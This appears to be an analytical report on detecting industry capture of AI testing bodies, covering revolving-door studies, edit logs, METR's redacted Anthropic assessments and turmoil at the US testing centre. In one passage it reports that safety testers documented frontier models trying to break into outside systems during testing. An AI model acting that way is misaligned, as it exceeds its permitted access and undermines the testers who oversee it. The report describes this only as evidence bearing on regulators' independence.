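The SEC study compared lawyers with other lawyers, while the patent study compared each examiner's treatment of different firms. An official can be tougher than colleagues in general and still go easy on one prospective employer. In the patent study, later patents cited patents granted by departing examiners 6% to 9% more than those granted by their colleagues, which suggests that departing examiners generally made better decisions, except on applications from firms that might hire them. An investigator who looked only at an official's average record would miss this favouritism.

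The two jobs also reward different behaviour. Being tough helps an SEC lawyer impress defence firms, because they can all see who won a large case in open court. A patent examiner may gain more from being agreeable, because each decision passes between one examiner and one law firm, with both names on the cover sheet, and the examiner's supervisor usually approves it with little scrutiny.

Both studies mainly concern people leaving an agency. For people who came from industry, deHaan and colleagues used a smaller set of 195 observations and found no systematic difference between lawyers from private law firms and the rest. They also mention two older studies, which found that members of the US broadcasting regulator who had worked in the industry were more supportive of it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó objected that those studies could hardly separate the effect of the earlier job from that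 of party affiliation. The same difficulty would arise at an AI testing body if a government that favoured light regulation also preferred to appoint people from the companies.

### What this predicts for AI testers

Leniency to win a job, toughness to show skill, and shared expertise would each leave a different pattern in an AI tester's work.

| Account | A tester who is about to join a developer | A tester who came from a developer |
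|---|---|---|
| Leniency to win a job | Is softer on that developer, and on others that might make an offer, especially when they are hiring | Is softer on the former employer only if hoping to return |
| Toughness to show skill | Finds more flaws than colleagues do, and makes sure that developers notice | Works as hard as anyone else who wants a job in industry |
| Shared expertise | Does not change as the departure approaches | Finds more flaws in models like the ones they helped to build, and a blind re-test confirms their judgements |

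Former employees may also still hold a developer's beliefs. A tester who came to believe at a company that a certain risk is small would probably be lenient about that risk in every developer's models, whereas a tester who wanted to return to the company would favour only that company.

The same AI tester can be tough in looking for flaws and lenient in describing them. The developer sees the flaws in detail, while ministers and the public read summaries that the tester helps write. A tester who wants a job at the company has good reason to impress its engineers by breaking the model's safeguards, and then to describe the result gently in the summary. Investigators should therefore examine the technical findings and the wording of the summary separately, because a long list of flaws does not show that the tester described them candidly to the government.

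Admiration is harder to rule out here than in the patent study. Tabakovic and Wollmann could largely dismiss it because the employers were established law firms, and examiners were unlikely to have strong and differing personal feelings about them. But a tester might believe that one AI developer takes safety more seriously than its rivals, and so both trust its models and want to work there. Comparing years of heavy and light hiring would help, because that belief should not change with the number of vacancies.

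The number of cases is also very small. Suppose some testers leave for developers, and investigators compare each tester's description of the future employer's model with a description of the same findings by someone who did not know who had tested it. Even if every tester's description was softer, investigators would need at least six testers to get a result below the usual 5% threshold on the sign test used for blind re-tests (2/64, or 3.1%). A body with about 100 technical staff might take years to lose six people who had tested their next employer's models.

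Financial ties are easier to check than intentions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for outside evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Government testers who kept shares from an earlier job at an AI company would have a stake in that company's results even if they never wanted to work there again. But the shares would show only an incentive, and an investigator would still need evidence that it affected the tester's work.

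### Matching requests to changes in rules

When a US agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and issues a final version. Researchers can record what each comment asked for, such as a stricter or looser rule, and check whether the changes between the draft and the final version match one group's requests more than another's.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied business influence on rulemaking in a 2006 article, *A Bias Towards Business?*. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues' *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), that article and related work showed that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Earlier studies had found little sign of this, and some recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments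 find at best weak links between what commenters request and the final rules.

A match between a company's request and a change establishes three of the four links, because the company wanted something, asked for it and got it. It does not establish that the request caused the change, which is why Wallach objected to Susan Yackee's later study. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. If companies supply more of these, they could succeed more often without having captured anyone.

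An agency's own account of whom it listened to is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. If a testing body thanks a developer for "valuable feedback" in a report, the investigator still has to find out whether the feedback changed anything.

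Tran and colleagues studied what commenters submit to officials working on AI policy. They were interested in "information capture", in which companies gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. After removing short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

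Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. More than half of the organisations examined cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all such citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

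That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. Many of the proposals have not led to regulation, so the study had no outcome to test influence against, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Counting citations also misses some of what companies know. A developer could describe unpublished results from its own models without citing anything, and the study left out supplementary attachments such as reports. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so companies may leave some of this work to them. Companies that deal directly with a testing body also have little need for public comments, because they can speak to the testers when they hand over a model.

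### Drafts, requested edits and access terms

For a testing body, the equivalent of a proposed and a final rule is an early and a late draft of the same report. Evaluators can publish a comparison of the two. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix explaining how the versions differ. A government body could keep the same record privately for auditors when the details are too sensitive to publish.

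The drafts become much more informative if the body also logs every requested edit, with the date, the reason given and the decision. An investigator could then use the log to estimate what would have happened without the company's influence. Suppose experts judge whether the test evidence supports each request, without knowing who made it. They find 20 unsupported requests from companies and 20 from reviewers in other parts of government. The testing body accepted 12 of the companies' unsupported requests and 3 of the reviewers'.

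If the body had treated the companies like the reviewers, it would have accepted about 3 of their unsupported requests, so roughly 9 of the 12 it accepted need another explanation. If the body treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Better arguments would not explain the gap, because the experts had already judged the arguments. A minister's instruction to be accommodating could explain it, as could a contract that obliged the testers to accept certain edits. These numbers are invented, but a body that kept a log could do the same calculation with real ones.

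Because some requested edits correct real mistakes, the overall share of company requests that a body accepts is a poor measure of capture.

Investigators can also examine the access agreement between a developer and a testing body. It might specify how long the testers have, which safeguards the developer turns off, what the testers may publish and whether the company can block publication. Successive versions of the agreement would show who asked for which restriction. Suppose a company insists on a shorter testing period after a harsh report, the testers agree, and they then drop the tests that produced the harsh findings. If they keep running those tests on other developers' models, general budget cuts or better tools become less likely explanations. If they drop the tests for everyone, the investigator should look first at decisions made inside government.

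### Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment

The best public example of a company changing what an evaluator publishes involves an evaluator outside government. Between August and October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

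Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this material was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

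The statement documents almost the whole chain of influence. Anthropic wanted the information kept out and had it removed. METR would presumably have published at least some of it otherwise, since it regarded this evidence as central. The removal limited what readers could check, but METR does not report that it changed the conclusions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company on a sensitive point. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

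It is also unclear whether the redactions harmed the public. If Anthropic's explanation is right, publishing the removed passages could have helped other companies develop AI faster, which many people would consider dangerous. It would also have helped Anthropic's competitors, so a purely commercial motive would have led to the same redactions. Only someone with access to the full text could sort the removed passages into those that would help rivals, those that would help attackers and those that would only embarrass the company.

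Redactions also vary from one assessment to another. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October, under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. The November assessment was more heavily redacted, but it also drew on far more internal data about how Anthropic does its research, so the heavier redactions do not show that Anthropic had gained more control over METR.

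Unlike a government body, METR is a private organisation. It works at the companies' invitation and regulates nobody, so even complete control of its reports would not be regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A government body is publicly funded, but ministers can order cuts for their own reasons. It can also send officials a complete report and publish a shortened one, in which case a redaction keeps information from the public without weakening the government's decisions.

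The disclosure rule would work just as well in government. A testing body could negotiate the right to say when a company had removed material, how much the conclusions depended on that material, and what reason the company gave. It should list cuts by ministers or security officials separately, because readers can't tell political control from corporate influence by looking at a blacked-out page. An inspector general could then read the full version and check whether the stated reasons were true.

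### When relying on industry is the honest choice

In Nolan McCarty's model of complex regulation, a regulator can depend on business for information and still serve the public. Moss and Carpenter conclude from it that an agency's design and industry's advantages are not enough to show capture. An investigator must also examine how attempts at influence turned into decisions.

An example much simpler than McCarty's model shows the reasoning. Suppose half of all new AI models are dangerous. Restricting a harmless model does the public 4 units of harm, and releasing a dangerous one does 10. Testers who cannot tell the two apart should restrict every model, because that does an average of 2 units of harm per model (half of 4), while releasing every model would do 5 (half of 10).

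Now suppose the developers offer to explain their models. They are quick to correct a false alarm but have less reason to point out a danger the testers have missed. With their help, the testers recognise every harmless model and 80% of the dangerous ones. The average loss falls to 1, because one model in ten is a dangerous one that the testers miss (0.1 × 10). A public-spirited body would accept the help, even though all its remaining mistakes would favour developers.

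This is an innocent answer to Kwak's question about how financial regulators could have made so many errors that suited the banks. Errors can lean one way because the information behind them is reliable in only one direction. In the example, if the testers recognised fewer than 60% of the dangerous models, relying on the developers would harm the public more than restricting everything. A body that knew this and still relied on them could not use the innocent explanation and would need another, such as an order from ministers.

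An investigator can use the files to help judge whether a developer gave the testers useful information, which changes what they know, or put pressure on them, which changes what they are willing to report. If a developer's explanation led the testers to run a new experiment, and the experiment supported the milder conclusion, the developer probably informed them. If the conclusion became milder while the test results and the testers' technical notes stayed the same, information is a poor explanation. Testers who check a sample of the developer's claims themselves are also harder to mislead. Moss and Carpenter add that dependence is not inevitable in every complex field, citing American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation itself produces outweighs the problem.

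### Ranking the traces

The table ranks the traces by how well they distinguish companies' influence from the rival explanations, starting with the best. The ranking is a judgement and is not based on measured frequencies.

| Trace | What it can establish | Main explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages show that testers softened a finding because of a company's threat or offer, while their technical assessment stayed the same | The company's action, the change and its cause | The finding was unimportant, or this happened only once |
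| The body accepts unsupported edits from companies far more often than from other reviewers | The companies' requests and their probable effect | Ministers told the body to be accommodating |
| Testers describe a future employer's flaws more mildly than other developers' flaws, especially when companies are hiring | The effect of job prospects | Sincere admiration for the company, or a small sample |
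| A company tightens its access terms after a harsh report, and testers drop the tests involved for that company alone | The company's action and a change in its favour | The new model did not need those tests |
| A company redacts evidence that the testers considered important | The company's action and its effect on publication | Real security or confidentiality concerns |
| A policy changes in the way that a company requested in public | A request, followed by a change | Better arguments, political control, or a change that officials had already planned |
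| Staff move between the body and the companies | A possible channel of influence | Both need the same scarce skills |
| Testers meet companies often and cite their research | Contact | Ordinary testing work |

Traces near the top are stronger but rarer. People who understand each other do not need to write down a threat or an offer, and researchers found the patent examiners' leniency only by comparing a very large number of decisions. An investigator who finds no incriminating message has learned little if the body kept no drafts or log of edits. Complete records showing that the testers regularly rejected unsupported requests from companies are good evidence that the companies did not control the testers' reports.

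## What research on capture in AI policy has shown

The two main empirical studies of capture in AI policy rely on interviews with experts and on news reports. They describe how AI companies try to influence policy, but do not measure whether the companies changed what a regulator or testing body did. Researchers have had no blind re-tests or logs of requested edits to study.

### Interviews with policy experts

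For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Their definition is close to Carpenter and Moss's but doesn't require the influence to be repeated.

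The researchers found experts through relevant institutions, lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and sought people with varied backgrounds and ideologies. They interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. They did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, which avoided self-serving accounts but excluded the people who know best what the companies intended.

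Interviewees named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The experts would therefore have struggled to agree on a benchmark. Wei and colleagues decline to say which outcomes count as capture because the goals are disputed, which leaves the first part of the three-part test open.

Most interviewees feared weak regulation, or none at all, which would be corrosive capture. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, rules that bind the businesses using a model but not its developer, and leaving companies to regulate themselves. Only three discussed effects on competition. One said AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation against rivals, and another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Some interviewees also worried about lax enforcement.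 None suggested that companies were trying to capture AI governance institutions by shaping how those institutions were designed.

The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials toward some problems and solutions, for example by presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China |
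| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Using executives' prestige and technical reputation to win deference |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content or hosting events with news outlets |
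| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving political money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

The table of channels probably prompted some of these answers, but the experts did not accept everything in it. Only one mentioned procedural obstruction, and only one mentioned flooding officials with information. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The researchers describe agreement as very high but give no statistic, because the coding was fairly easy and disagreements were few.

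The counts reflect what informed people believe, so an investigator can use them to decide where to look, but they do not measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The experts may also have drawn on the same few stories. Two of them separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who went to the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. That is good evidence of deliberate action for a company's benefit. To call it capture, a critic would also have to show that the exemption would harm the public and that legislators moved toward it because of the lobbying.

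Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding researchers and auditors independently of industry, tightening disclosure and ethics rules, and involving civil society groups before officials draft a law. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would do much, and many saw no workable remedy aimed specifically at cultural capture. The researchers also warn that limits on the revolving door could deprive governments of people who understand the technology. The interviews could not establish whether industry has captured AI policy, but most of these proposals would be useful even if it has not.

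### Capture mechanisms in 100 news articles

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss the articles, and the team developed a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms that enable capture.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
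| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, officials' stakes in companies |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium or a monopoly |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, bribery, retaliation |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Sponsoring research, hyping technology, playing down risks |

In a summary of their work, Birhane and colleagues use "corporate capture" for cases in which public bodies and their rules end up serving companies instead of the public. Their taxonomy covers much more than that. For example, if a privacy regulator fines an AI company for ignoring the law, a coder could record an instance of "disregard existing laws", even though the regulator did what the public would want.

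The team drew 25 of its 100 articles at random from a set that the experts had collected while following the subject. For the other 75, it searched Google News for three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which included AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept the 683 that came from Reuters, which researchers had rated highly for reliability, and had a word such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "summit" in the title. It then picked 181 whose titles looked relevant and sampled 75 of them.

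Two team members coded each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. This agreement is better than chance, since two people who each picked two of the 27 mechanisms at random would overlap only about 15% of the time. But it is low enough that a different pair of coders might have produced noticeably different counts.

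The coders then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label for which one of them thought the evidence insufficient. For example, one coder had labelled a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of the German government. The team narrowed that category to explicit threats and removed the label. Revising definitions like this is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but testing whether outsiders would apply them consistently would take new coders and new articles.

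The final count was 249 instances. Influence on public discourse was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law, mainly through disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%). Arguments used to justify capture appeared in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

These frequencies depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who are interested in capture probably notice and share articles about lobbying, while a news agency covering a summit also reports on many other things. Neither lobbying figure measures how much lobbying took place, because most of it never reaches the news.

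Of the ten coded revolving-door cases, six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, two in the United States and two in Britain, a government official held a stake in a company while in office. These cases establish conflicts of interest, but they do not show that any official made a different decision as a result.

An example in the paper's introduction comes closer to meeting the second part of the test. According to Birhane and colleagues, companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, and successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. An investigator could verify that shift by comparing the drafts, but the cause would be harder to establish because some European governments also wanted lighter rules. They also report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to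 keep the country attractive to technology companies.

Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive, does not try to quantify the extent of capture, and cannot show how the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their data support the narrower conclusion that the press has reported a wide range of tactics by AI companies and many conflicts of interest among officials.

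### Whether either study could have found no capture

Evidence supports a charge of capture only if it could have come out differently. The interview study could have found no capture, and to some extent it did. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were concerned about industry's influence. Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it was captured. This result carries some weight because the interviews were designed to investigate capture and none of the experts worked for a major AI developer.

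It also records what experts thought in early 2024, which is almost no evidence of how testing bodies behave in 2026. At that time, the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI, so companies had little to capture, and the British institute had been open for only about three months.

In the news study, coders could apply the label "no capture" only to single articles, and they used it for 11 of the 75 Reuters articles. They could not have used it for the other 25 articles, because the experts had collected those as material on capture. The label means that an article mentioned no mechanism of capture, which does not show that a regulator was independent. If companies lobbied a regulator constantly and it refused every request, the coders would still record lobbying each time.

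The taxonomy can also count opposite kinds of behaviour as capture. A company that calls AI safe may be coded as "undermining risks", one that calls it extremely powerful as "hyping technologies", and one that campaigns for safety as "ethics washing". The definitions are meant to prevent this by requiring, for example, that hype lack empirical evidence and that ethics washing lack meaningful action. But a coder often can't tell from a single news article whether those conditions are met.

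A fairer codebook would also record when regulators act against companies' wishes. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the British institute had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among new cases of models trying to break into outside systems. Coders should be able to count such an article as evidence of independence, though weak evidence, because a captured body might publish some embarrassing findings and hold back worse ones.

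Both studies also lack a comparison group. Researchers could choose 20 policy decisions that favored the companies and 20 that did not, and look for the same tactics in each. If companies lobbied officials in 18 of the favorable decisions and 17 of the others, lobbying would be useless as a sign of capture. Private meetings would be worth investigating as a possible sign if companies held them before 15 of the favorable decisions but only 4 of the others.

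### The case for a broader standard of proof

Both research teams give reasons to think that a demanding standard of evidence will miss much of the influence that matters. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public and political influence is hard to measure. Agenda-setting, the channel their experts named most often, can work before anyone has drafted a policy. Suppose a company's workshop persuades officials that cyber-attacks are the main danger from AI, so the testers never start work on other harms. The company then has no need to ask them to drop that work. An investigator would find no altered draft or logged request, and the officials would sincerely believe that they set their own priorities.

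Companies also control much of the evidence needed to prove capture. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the industry that might face regulation owns the data needed to study new technologies and is a major source of research funding. A standard that can be met only with internal documents therefore favours companies that keep them secret.

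Waiting for proof is also risky. Birhane and colleagues argue that safeguards become harder to introduce once capture is well under way. By the time anyone has proof, the officials who would have to act on it may no longer want to.

These are good reasons to take precautions before anyone has proved capture, but much weaker reasons to announce that it has occurred. Some measures Birhane and colleagues recommend, such as declaring conflicts of interest and making rulemaking more transparent, would do little harm at an honest regulator.

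Agenda-setting can also leave evidence. A testing body's work plans list the risks it means to examine, and an investigator could compare the plans from before and after an industry workshop. If the body dropped a risk without new technical evidence, while testers in another country who had not attended kept it, the workshop would be a plausible cause. That comparison would miss assumptions the testers had held from the beginning. To look for those, an investigator could ask specialists with no ties to the companies to rank the risks without seeing the body's list. A large difference would show which choices the body ought to explain, though it would not prove the body wrong.

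Anyone who adopts a broader standard should also say what would count as evidence against capture. If documents are treated as evidence of influence and missing documents as evidence of hidden influence, an honest testing body cannot clear itself. Repeatedly adding risks to the agenda over companies' objections could reasonably count in a body's favor, since a body that does this is probably not letting companies set its agenda.

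### The missing study of a testing body

Other recent research mostly examines who took part in making AI policy and what they wanted. *Regulating AI* (2026) looked at committees that advise US states and found that industry seemed to have the most central role in most of them, followed by government and academia. Some of the committees' advice was so general that nobody could tell whether it moved policy toward the companies. Alaska's committee, for instance, proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI".

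*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed what organisations told the White House before it issued its AI Action Plan. Companies broadly wanted light regulation but differed among themselves, while civil society groups emphasised risk and accountability. The analysis came out before the plan did, so it could not show whose views prevailed. The professional association IAPP later found that the plan went further than commenters had suggested in promising faster permits for data centres and chip factories. This may be because companies asked for more in private than in public, but it is at least as likely that an elected government was pursuing its own aims.

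As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure companies' effect on the results or decisions of an AI testing body. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper about having many private regulators oversee AI, had already called on researchers to design formal tests for collusion. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (November 2026) observed that the leading AI companies largely control what outside evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. They argue that this exposes evaluation to capture, but they do not measure whether it has changed any results.

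Such a study would need a benchmark written in advance, access to unpublished reports, and two assessments of the same models. Governments have produced something like the two assessments. According to NIST, the American and British bodies ran separate tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release, covering its abilities in cyber operations, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with the same four earlier models. But NIST calls the tests "complementary", so a difference in results might only reflect different tasks.

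The study would also need enough models. If a testing body were lenient, and for three out of four models blind re-tests found more danger than it had reported, researchers would have to re-test about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the leniency at the usual 5% threshold. A body that tests a dozen important models a year would need two and a half years to reach that number, unless several countries pooled their results.

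Finally, researchers would need companies' influence to vary for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are. New state laws could help create this variation. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, and that a pilot programme in Connecticut lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. If Connecticut assigned these organisations to developers at random, and paid some from a common fund while developers paid the others, researchers could repeat much of the Gujarat experiment. The results would apply most directly to private evaluators.

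A government testing body could run a simpler experiment on itself. For a randomly chosen half of its reports, the testers would finalize their conclusions before the developer saw a draft. For the other half, they would show the developer the draft first, as usual. Experts who did not know which group a report belonged to would then rate the severity of its conclusions. If the conclusions were consistently milder when developers had seen the draft first, the developers' comments would be the cause, because nothing else would differ systematically between the groups. Blind re-tests of the same models could then show whether the testers had corrected mistakes or abandoned accurate findings in response to those comments.

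## A worked diagnosis: the US testing centre in 2025 and 2026

The US testing centre has changed leaders twice since April 2026, publishes assessments of Chinese AI models but not of American ones, and has staff who reportedly answer to the White House. Most of these facts are better evidence of political control than of capture by AI companies, though a critic could present each as a sign of capture. The documents that could prove or rule out capture are in unpublished government and company files.

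### A benchmark for the centre

The benchmark suggested earlier covers testing before release, comparable effort for each developer and full reporting to officials. To suit the US centre, it should also require the centre to publish its findings on American and foreign models under the same rule, withholding only details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

The publication rule is the easiest part of the benchmark to dispute. NIST's list of the centre's duties includes assessing the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but it mentions backdoors and other malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. Someone who thinks foreign models are the greater threat would expect more public reports on them. Someone else could answer that a flaw in a popular American model endangers more Americans. Evidence about which models people use and how badly each can fail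 could settle part of this disagreement, so the benchmark is refutable. But anyone writing the benchmark in December 2026 already knows that the centre's publications are uneven, so they should give a failure on this rule less weight than a failure on the other three.

### From the renaming to the missing web page

In February 2025, before the centre was renamed, neither the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, nor NIST had a permanent leader (Fortune, 2025). That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it its industry-friendly mandate. He explained that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so his remark is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what the testers had been doing.

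In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then dropped him within days. Sources conflict on whether he ever held the job. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave the centre, but the outlet later corrected this.

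Both versions could be true if Burns started work before the paperwork was complete. The government's personnel file would show the start date, but the diagnosis hardly depends on it, because in either version the administration chose Burns and quickly changed its mind. The reason for the change matters more, but Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, and the explanation involving Anthropic comes from the press. That explanation is plausible because Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

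The centre's other staff make it more plausible that officials objected to Anthropic in particular. In July, Transformer described Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. If officials had objected to ties with AI companies in general, they would have had a reason to remove Christiano as well. The comparison is imperfect, since a director has more influence than a member of staff.

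On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but did not mention Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Those partnerships, the 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, were "ongoing", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

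The page disappeared within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page, and that the reason was unclear. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, someone told the centre's staff to take the page down but not why. The article describes a fight between the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides who thought any regulation would slow American companies down. That fight is a likely reason for the removal, but no official has confirmed it. The agreements seem to have survived, since Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing.

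The deleted page also contained a number that people often misquote. NIST wrote that the centre had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that remained unreleased. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) called this a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", but NIST's list of the centre's news shows only a handful of published assessments. Most of the work was never public, so the next event looks less serious than it would if officials had shut down a long series of published evaluations.

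### From the June order to the White House

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier, and the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

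Fall left in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Fall had resigned, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not said so in April, when it called Fall the "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership Fall would bring.

Little evidence supports the claim that Fall was forced out. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, makes the claim in a letter of 13 August asking Lutnick to explain events at the centre (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna first writes that Fall "resigned" and later that, according to public reporting, the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The articles he cites for this include the Wall Street Journal story, which appeared six weeks before Fall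 left, and Transformer's, which still describes Fall as the centre's lead. Fall may have left under pressure, but these two articles could not have reported it.

The centre has had no permanent director since. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head, although Commerce said in July that it expected to name someone within weeks. The administration imposed the term "Super Intelligence" on the whole executive branch, which is enough to explain the centre's second renaming in September.

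In October, the administration moved to bring the centre closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

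*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The October plan and the November report may describe the same change at different stages, or officials may have dropped the formal transfer. Either way, the White House appears to direct people who formally work for the head of NIST.

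### What the centre published after the June order

ABC News's further claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. Since the June order, NIST's list has gained assessments of three Chinese models, a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

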